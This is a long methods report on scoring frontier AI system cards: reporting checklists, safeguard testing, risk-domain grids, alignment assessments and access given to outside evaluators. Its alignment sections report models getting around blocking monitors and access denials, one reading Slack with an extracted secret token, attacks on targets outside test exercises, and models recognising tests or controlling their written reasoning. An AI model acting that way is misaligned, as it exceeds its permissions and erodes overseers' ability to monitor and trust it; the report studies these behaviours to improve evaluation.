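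A developer can withhold details that could help an attacker and still receive credit if it shares those details with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM assesses only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini. The team sent its judgements to the companies' safety staff for comment before finalising them.

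Across the three reports, at least one test partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one fully satisfied eight. But these totals combine the best parts of all the reports. The scores for single tests are much lower:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on errors in lab procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
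| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions, on biology research (its highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its highest count for any test | 5 of 19 (26%) |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most for judging a safety claim, because if a developer concludes that a model is below its danger threshold without saying what score would have put it above, readers can't tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

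Two examples show how much the omissions can affect a reader's judgement. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which favours the model in that comparison. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder format that requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers couldn't know that the harder one might show an improvement.

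The study is a useful baseline, but it shares authors with STREAM, the standard came out after all three reports, and the study deliberately covers companies that already published a lot. It also records an impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, but three reports from one spring can't establish a trend.

A few of STREAM's questions, applied to xAI's virology results from 2026, give a sense of how the scoring works:

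| Does the card give... | Grok 4.20 (8 pages) | Grok 4.5 (22 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the safeguards during the test? | Yes: off | Not for this test |
| A human score for comparison? | Yes: 22%, against the model's 54% | No |
| The number of questions? | No | No |
| The number of runs or a margin of error? | No | No |
| A sample question? | No | No |
| The score that would signal danger? | No | No |

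The shorter card does better. In the longer one, xAI gives a score of 65.5% and calls the model's dual-use knowledge "sub-threshold", but doesn't give the threshold in the biology section.

### Results with and without safeguards

The first question in that table should have its own column. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both sets of results. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after getting around them, for instance by using a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's refusals) or stealing the model. Testing with the safeguards in place indicates whether they work.

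Neither the test for dangerous abilities nor the test for refusals is enough on its own to decide on a release. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be acceptable as a controlled online service. Releasing its weights would be unsafe, because anyone could train the refusals away. A model with weak refusals but no dangerous abilities may be safe for now, though its developer should fix the refusals before building a more capable model.

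Bowen and colleagues reviewed six companies in early 2025 and found that they rarely reported both:

- **OpenAI** did so for o1, with specific scores on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.
- **Anthropic** tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often they refused, and published no results with safeguards.
- **Google** reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.
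- **Meta** summed up its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't specify the version tested.
- **Alibaba** gave a brief account of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests.
- **DeepSeek** included no safety evaluation in the V3 card.

One difficulty with the proposal is that a version without safeguards may not exist. Developers often train a model to refuse at the same time as they train its other behaviour, so they would have to build a helpful-only version for this purpose. Labels are also unreliable. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Detailed results could also help attackers, so the paper recommends giving the full results to government bodies and publishing at least whether the model crossed each threshold.

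xAI's 2026 cards come closer to the proposal without fully meeting it. For Grok 4.20, the company reports dangerous capabilities without safeguards and refusal rates with them. For Grok 4.5, it gives a score of 80.4% without safeguards on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and measures refusals on a different test, HackerBench. A reader learns something from each but can't calculate how much the safeguards reduce the danger, because that requires the same test in both conditions. The coder should distinguish "both, same test" from "both, different tests".

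The CyberGym results also show how refusals can distort a capability score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.0%, and xAI explains in a footnote that the model refused every task. Without the footnote, readers could conclude that one of the strongest models of 2026 was unable to do any of the tasks.

Meta's documentation has changed since that single sentence on Llama 3.1. *AI Transparency Atlas* lists safeguards and critical risks among the main subjects of Meta's 2025 documentation for Llama 4, along with environmental footprint and quantization, a way of shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware. Meta's 2026 models belong to a new family, Muse. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares what developers disclose, includes Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. Llama 4 and a documented Muse Spark score the same on the existence measure. To find out whether Meta now reports more about safety,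 a researcher would have to score both families' documents against one checklist and compare the items, including whether Meta gives results without safeguards.

### Products built on the models

A card for a model may not cover the products built on it. An AI agent, for example, combines a model with tools, memory and permission to act, so it can do harm that the model alone could not. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, and gave the developers four weeks to correct it. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

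The index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, on topics such as guardrails, evaluations and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 (56%) were empty. Business workflow agents were missing 66% of their entries, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Nine agents had published capability benchmarks, often without published safety evaluations.

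These counts don't mean that 25 agents ran on untested models, because most used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which often have cards. The researchers deliberately recorded only information specific to the agent. They also distinguished "none found" from "none", much as the coding sheet here separates "not stated" from "no". But a model's card is a weak substitute for the agent's. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer said that critical behaviours come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the underlying model.

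Small differences between versions of the index are a reason to save the data as well as the documents. The paper reports 227 empty fields out of 1,350 across all subjects, while the university's announcement gives 198. The paper also lists four agents with their own cards in its findings but only two in a case study. Four is the better figure to use because both the findings and the announcement name all four agents.

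## Measuring what is tested: dangerous capabilities and alignment

A checklist like STREAM grades how fully a developer reports a test. The coder also needs to record which dangers the developer tested for and what kind of test it used, and a grid works well for this. The rows are five risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment and manipulation. Automated AI research is included because a model that could do its developer's research might speed up progress beyond the developer's ability to test the results. The columns are four types of test:

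- **Question sets**: fixed questions or prompts with a scoring method.
- **Agent tasks**: the model works through many steps with software tools, for example to break into a simulated network.
- **Expert red-teaming**: specialists probe the model freely and judge how much it helps them.
- **Trials with human participants**: researchers measure what people do with the model's help, or how it affects them, against a comparison group.

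One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" among developers. A grid whose rows cover the same domains omits the same risks. Someone studying self-harm, for instance, would have to add a row.

The coder fills a cell only if the developer names a test of that type and reports a result or conclusion for that model. The coder chooses the cell based on the test's content, not its section heading. Meta covers both automated AI research and misalignment under the heading of loss of control, so that section counts in both rows. OpenAI describes some of its cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra as "expert-led", but they count as agent tasks because the experts only supervised and could not give the model any ideas.

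Here is the grid for GPT-5.5, based on the institute's summary of the system card:

| Domain | Question sets | Agent tasks | Expert red-teaming | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Virology, lab protocols, tacit knowledge | Picking out proteins that bind | Open-ended probing by outside researchers | Not stated |
| Cyber | Not stated | Capture the flag, simulated networks, flaws in real software | Open-ended probing by outside researchers | Not stated |
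| Automated AI research | Not stated | Fixing research bugs, machine-learning competitions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misalignment | Deception on typical ChatGPT prompts | Replayed coding sessions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manipulation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Eight of the 20 cells are filled, and none of them is in the last column.

### OpenAI's tests from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

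OpenAI's earlier models have entries in several of the same cells. The entries for GPT-4 are expert red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity, those for o1 are biological and chemical scores, and those for GPT-5 are expert red-teaming in biology and external tests for scheming.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) fills most of the cells that GPT-5.5 filled, but often with different tests. The institute's summary lists about 15 internal tests of dangerous capabilities for GPT-5.5. Between that release in April 2026 and Astra's in September, OpenAI retired or replaced at least seven of them:

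| Test used for GPT-5.5 | Domain | OpenAI's reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capture the flag | Cyber | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | Saturated |
| VulnLMP | Cyber | Replaced by automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments |
| Monorepo-Bench | AI research | Becoming saturated |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | AI research | Some problems were unsolvable under test conditions |
| Protein binding | Biological | Flaws in the test, including a clue to the answer |
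| DNA sequence design | Biological | Scored against another model's predictions, not lab results |

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart.

The protein-binding test shows why the coder should record the reason for a removal. The model saw five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to the target. It wasn't supposed to know how many did, but some interim checkpoints worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0.0% on this test, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Someone looking only at the scores would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at biological design.

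OpenAI is replacing the two retired biology tests with three that use unpublished laboratory data, which a model can't have seen in training. In one of them, the model receives daily genetic data from a 30-day experiment on viruses that infect bacteria and must predict which mutations will appear next. OpenAI reported results on the old tests one last time alongside the new ones. This is good practice because researchers can use both sets of scores for the same model to connect the old series to the new one.

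Tests can also change while keeping their names. OpenAI adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, and says the changes slightly raised scores overall. The coding sheet therefore needs to record each test's version, the first and last release it appeared in, and the stated reason for any removal.

A developer can also drop a whole domain. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The institute found no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI assigned Astra a risk level only in the three remaining categories: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Google, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework. A researcher who takes the grid's rows from each company's current framework will not see that a domain is missing, so every developer's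 grid needs to keep a manipulation row.

### Alignment assessments

Anthropic first included a separate alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. By early 2026, it was also using these assessments to decide on internal use of its models, as in the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model than Mythos Preview, at several stages. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company reviewed episodes from training, tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task without detection, ran behavioural audits, and monitored use by its own staff. It then analysed eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. Six came from the Mythos Preview assessment, and Anthropic added harm through other AI developers' research and harm through major governments because outsiders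 would have access to Opus 4.7. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

For an alignment section, the coder should record whether the developer examined the model's behaviour during training, in constructed tests and in real or simulated use, and whether it reached an overall judgement of risk. These are better measures than the section's length, which is a poor guide to its value for the same reasons that apply to the whole card. Opus 4.7 has an entry for all four.

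OpenAI expanded its alignment tests a great deal for Astra. Several place the model in front of an obstacle and measure how often it tries to get around it:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | 5% | 0% |
| The work environment gives a warning or denies access | 64% | 19% |
| A hard cyber task has an easier, unauthorised target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |

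OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have practised on them. OpenAI developed the third after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and says it did not build training environments to match that test. These details are worth recording in a separate column, since a model may do well on an alignment test simply because it trained on something similar.

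OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag misaligned behaviour. Astra received 34 flags at the second-highest severity level and Sol received 73. Neither received any at the highest level. This test uses ordinary work instead of situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, and it found different kinds of problems. In one case, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

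Even a zero on a well-designed alignment test applies only to the situation tested. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. OpenAI's own test with an unauthorised target had found no such attacks. In a count of alignment tests, the UK AISI and OpenAI results would be equivalent, though a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of the model.

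### What nine companies reported

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets from July 2026 describe the tests on one flagship model from each of nine companies. The institute doesn't publish totals by domain, so the counts below are this report's own:

| Domain | Companies reporting tests | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Cyber | 5 | The same five |
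| Automated AI research | 4 | The same five except xAI |
| Misalignment | 5 | The same five |
| Manipulation | 2 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

The sheets contain no such tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Those cells should be "not stated".

The biological and AI research counts are straightforward, but two others depend on coding rules. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. The institute lists the score but notes that it is not related to risk assessment. Counting it would raise the cyber total to six. There is a case for counting it, because the test is the same however the developer uses it, but the sheet doesn't record any conclusion about danger based on the score. The safest approach is to count it in the grid and record in another column that the developer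 didn't use it to assess risk.

Tests for manipulation are harder to count. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and listed both under "concerning propensities". Meta's cyber tests covered social engineering, the manipulation of people to get into computer systems. Including these tests would raise the count from two companies to four. The stricter count is better for this row because neither xAI nor Meta tested whether its model could change people's beliefs or political behaviour. Anthropic tested this with scenarios about voter suppression and domestic polarisation.

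The sheets also show only one model per company at one moment. The xAI sheet covers Grok 4.1, from November 2025. By the time the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, xAI had already published a card for Grok 4.20 that included an automated alignment audit. A trend based on the Index would therefore show xAI's audit at least one edition late.

### Why the number of tests is a poor measure

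Counting the tests in a system card gives a saturated test the same weight as a more informative one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on the 35 capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, so even a much more capable model could hardly score higher. Anthropic acknowledges that the latest models have saturated nearly all tests of this kind, but it kept Cybench in the card. A harder test, in which models tried to attack a version of the Firefox browser, was more informative. Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but far less often than Mythos Preview.

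New tests can also saturate quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. In one challenge, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used it instead. OpenAI then built another version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still far outperformed Sol on that version, so the gain was real, but the original 100% does not reliably measure its size.

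A nearly saturated test can still detect a decline. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), and the blogger thezvi argued in *GPT 5.5* that this was too high for a realistic test. The criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure how safe users are from a determined attacker, but the test did detect a regression when GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%.

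Some tests have no influence on the decision they appear to support. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7's ability to automate AI research with tasks such as speeding up low-level code and training a small language model, but stated that it didn't use the results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for that capability. It relied instead on whether its models' overall capabilities were improving at double the earlier pace, and on a senior official's judgement of whether the model could replace research staff. Those may be better grounds for the decision, but anyone who counted the tasks would credit Anthropic with a large body of evidence that played no part in it.

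The sheet should therefore have a column for whether the developer used each test in a decision, reported it as background, or didn't say which. Google's misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro fall between the first two categories. Google compares the scores with alert thresholds but calls the domain exploratory and hasn't set explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

### How hard the tests push the model

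Helpful-only versions matter most where a model refuses many questions. Astra's biology results give a sense of the size of the effect. OpenAI ran four question sets on the ordinary model and calculated each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Threshold from human experts | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
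| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra is above or below the threshold for tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that rarely gets written down, depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's adjustment gives an upper bound, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. Testing a helpful-only version measures the capability directly, and OpenAI did this for the more advanced biological design tests. It made little difference there. For example, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 on predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells and the ordinary model scored 0.42, both far below the threshold of 0.75.

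The thresholds in the table also differ in what they represent. For virology, 36 experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and OpenAI set the threshold near the score of the best fifth. For tacit knowledge, OpenAI used the most common expert answer to each question, which is a much tougher standard than the typical expert's score. For the design tests, OpenAI has no human scores and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A column containing only "human baseline: yes" omits these differences, so the coder should record the number of people, their qualifications and the statistic used.

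Developers also have to put effort into drawing out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, more time to reason, or repeated attempts. Attempts are the easiest to compare. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's capture-the-flag results on this 12-attempt basis. Such scores don't belong on the same trend line as single-attempt scores. The 12-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the single-attempt score to one who will be caught after a single failure.

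OpenAI used extensive elicitation in its hardest test of Astra. It asked the model to find new flaws in a widely used web browser and gave it source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra took 29 hours, longer than a one-day test would have allowed, to produce a working attack on a build that lacked some of the product's protections. It needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release.

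Other developers report weaker elicitation. Meta ran its most sensitive biological tests without external tools and calls the results a lower bound. Google left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because they needed internet access. More reasoning doesn't always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, so testing only the mode expected to be strongest would have underestimated the model's cyber capabilities. The coder should record the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time or tokens, and every mode tested.

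### Models that recognise tests

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

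OpenAI found much less test awareness in its replayed coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, probably because real work looks less like a test. When it removed the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness and repeated the comparison, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Repeating the comparison this way is the best practice to look for, so the column could use a simple scale: no check reported, a rate reported, or a rate reported and the main result recalculated without the affected cases.

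All these rates depend on the model putting its suspicions into words. This is becoming a problem because Astra's written reasoning is shorter than Sol's, and Astra has more control over it. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed OpenAI's instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may be less aware of them or may have stopped writing down that it notices them. The rate should therefore appear next to whatever the developer reports about how readable the model's reasoning is.

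### Whether the tested version was the released one

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai each released the same version that went through their final round of safety tests. This alone can mean little, since Z.ai's sheet gives no details of its tests. Apart from Google, the sheets for the other four companies don't include information on whether the tested and released versions were the same.

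Google changed its model after the final round. According to the sheet, Google described all the changes in its documentation. That may be true of Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the shorter documentation for 3.1 Pro left out some very minor fine-tuning, as described earlier.

The qualification "the final round" also matters. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included several earlier checkpoints, and Apollo worked with a "near-final" version of Astra, so the coder should fill in this column separately for each test.

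Developers sometimes don't test a released model in a particular domain and instead rely on results from a related model. ConductAtlas notes that GPT-5.5 Pro generally relies on the safety results for GPT-5.5. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version specialised in biology, OpenAI ran new biological tests but reused GPT-5.5's assessment of AI self-improvement, arguing that the extra training data was unrelated to that subject. Reusing results is sensible for Rosalind but harder to justify for a Pro model that differs by thinking longer, since extra reasoning can itself raise capability. Both cases should be coded as "inherited", with the name of the model tested.

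### Human uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at a task relevant to causing harm. Google says it uses such evidence because written tests capture hands-on laboratory knowledge poorly, so a model's high score may not mean that it makes its users more dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute states that no company conducts these trials for the flagship models in its Index. Yet the same report's sheet for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from a laboratory trial among the biological evidence. According to a later entry, Panoplia Laboratories ran this randomised trial, in which novices worked on a biological task in a real laboratory using models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not 3.1 Pro. The trial is relevant evidence, but it did not test the flagship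 model.

A single yes-or-no column can't represent this, and two coders could reasonably give opposite answers. Splitting it into "trial on this model" and "trial on an earlier model cited" solves the problem. The same split works for Anthropic, which ran two trials with Opus 4.6 and none with Opus 4.7. Anthropic's general description of its process mentions uplift trials, so a coder relying on it would wrongly record one for Opus 4.7. For Astra, OpenAI refers to earlier laboratory studies and says further studies might change its conclusion that the model needs "High" biological safeguards.

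The institute's "no company" claim is also stronger than its evidence. Only the Anthropic entry establishes that the flagship's evaluation had no uplift trial. The sheets list the other eight models as "Not Mentioned", which counts as "not stated" under the rules used here. The evidence supports the weaker claim that none of the nine companies reported an uplift trial on its flagship.

One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did have a trial with human participants, though it wasn't an uplift trial, in which participants stand in for attackers. Google measured how conversations with its models changed people's beliefs, so the participants were the potential victims of manipulation. The odds of a change with Gemini 3.1 Pro were up to 3.6 times those with a non-AI comparison, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below Google's alert threshold. In the grid, this study appears in the model's manipulation cell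 under human trials. Its biological cell is marked "not stated", with a note that Google cited a trial on 2.5 Pro.

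## Measuring testing by outside organisations

The test grid doesn't show whether the developer's own staff or someone else produced a result, so outside testing needs its own sheet. The simplest figure from that sheet is the number of named outside organisations that tested a model before its release.

### Counting named evaluators

This count covers organisations, so it excludes the individual experts who probed GPT-4 for OpenAI. The organisation must have tested the model itself, before outside users had access. The count therefore excludes the summer 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, because OpenAI describes those models as publicly released. Each evaluator needs a fixed identifier because names change. ARC Evals is now METR, and Pattern Labs is now Irregular. Government institutes go in a separate column.

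| Release | Named evaluators outside government |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1: ARC Evals |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 1: ARC Evals |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | None named |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | None named |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7: Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, METR, Microsoft, Pattern Labs, SecureBio |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 1: Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | At least 1: METR |
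| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | At least 1: Apollo Research |

The entries for 2025 come from a table in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Counting government institutes would add two organisations to GPT-5's total (UK AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart) and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It would also add one to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since Google told Fortune that UK AISI had tested the model.

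Records are sparse after the first two rows. In the spring of 2024, there was no public sign that METR had received special access to any unreleased model since Claude 2, although many people in AI safety assumed that it had. Google used outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had access to a February 2024 checkpoint for several weeks and could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked on it full-time and others for one to three days a week. Google didn't name these groups, so "none named" doesn't necessarily mean that there were none. By the end of 2024, METR and Apollo Research had both published reports on OpenAI's o1.

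The count of seven for GPT-5 is generous because it includes Microsoft, which was a major investor in OpenAI. Excluding evaluators with a financial stake in the developer would reduce it to six. The entries for 2026 are minimums because they include only evaluators whose findings are public, so they don't show that outside testing fell from seven organisations to one.

Developers' survey answers changed in both directions between the institute's two editions. Meta had nothing to report for Llama 4 in 2025 but said in 2026 that it had commissioned external testing. Z.ai reported in 2025 that a research academy under China's industry ministry had evaluated GLM-4.6, but said in 2026 that it had commissioned no testing before release.

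### Different kinds of outside work

The names on the list can represent very different amounts of work. A red teamer may spend about ten hours probing a model, while a specialist team may use automated tests that took thousands of hours to build.

OpenAI distinguishes three forms of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to the model. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys about how useful it was. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own.

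OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. To find out whether an attacker could train the model into a biological or cyber threat, the company tried to do so itself, which took infrastructure that few outside organisations have. Assessors spent several weeks reviewing the results and recommending changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

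That gives outsiders' advice a visible effect, which many independent evaluations lack. But advice isn't testing, so the sheet needs a column for the type of work outsiders did. It should also have one row for each evaluator on each release, because two evaluators of the same model can work under very different terms.

### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for coding those terms. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is measured separately here, so only the first two matter for this sheet.

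With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. They may also get the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the ability to switch off filters. But they learn only from the answers they sample. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing one.

Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text, and can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can use this to remove refusals and see what the model can do without them.

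White-box access covers the whole model, so evaluators can read and change its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and fine-tune it towards any objective they define. They can then look for internal signs of deception or deliberate underperformance that don't appear in its output. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators having this access to a closed model.

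Developers can share four kinds of information with outside testers: training data, the set-up of the deployed product, internal test results and safeguards. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure means bare assertions. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts.

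The paper combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, reasoning, a helpful-only version and filters off | System prompt, assertions about internal tests | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
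| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective | Full internal reports, contents of datasets | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. They describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes information about the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which their taxonomy classes as substantial. An evaluator with an ordinary API key and a system prompt has much less access than AL1 provides.

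Here is the scheme applied to two models from 2025, using the companies' survey answers and OpenAI's published account:

| Access | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters off | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | Yes | No |
| Early checkpoints | Yes | Not stated |
| Written reasoning | Yes, for several evaluators | Not stated |
| Fine-tuning or log-probabilities | Not stated | No |
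| Internal test results | Selected results | Not stated |

GPT-5's outside testers had all the black-box items but not the time that AL1 requires. The two "no" entries for Gemini are based on Google's answer that the highest level of access it gave anyone was black-box access with filters off.

Gemini's row also has a problem with dates. Google said the evaluators used "Preview 05-06", a label that suggests May 2025, but outside users had had a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro since late March. By the definition of release used here, the evaluators tested an updated version of a model already in use. Their testing counts as pre-deployment only if release is defined as general availability.

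The survey records the highest access any evaluator received, which can make a developer's usual practice look better than it is. It also relies on what developers report. xAI's answers about Grok 4 were the best of all. It said that it had given evaluators a helpful-only or base model, allowed one of them more than five weeks, and finished all external tests before broad internal use. But it named no evaluator and released the model without a card. The sheet should therefore record whether each answer comes from the developer or the evaluator.

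Evaluators' own reports are better evidence. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. A coder can fill in most of a row from that list, recording the model access as black-box and the questionnaire answers as closer to assertions than to full reports.

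A fixed scale can require more access than a test needs. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have enough access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions may need only the finished product. One checking whether training could remove those refusals needs to fine-tune the model, and the forum recommends allowing this wherever users can fine-tune the model themselves. AEF-1 also recommends sharing system prompts, training details, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

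Both the level of access and whether it was sufficient are worth coding. The level allows comparisons across years, and a separate yes or no for sufficiency shows whether the evaluator could support its conclusion. Only the evaluator can really judge whether its access was sufficient, so sufficiency should be coded as "not stated" unless the evaluator's report addresses it.

### Who controls the findings

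An evaluator can have excellent access but little independence. The evidence on independence is poorer than the evidence on access, because evaluators have rarely reported it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an evaluation, covering who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered these subjects, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive).

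The reports averaged 1.25 on what was tested and 1.15 on how, but 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity, the category for selection and payment. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on integrity, and none gave full information. All seven reports by METR, Apollo and UK AISI scored zero on it. The study scored only the reporting, so a low score doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest. Because of these gaps, anyone coding older releases will have to enter "not stated" very often.

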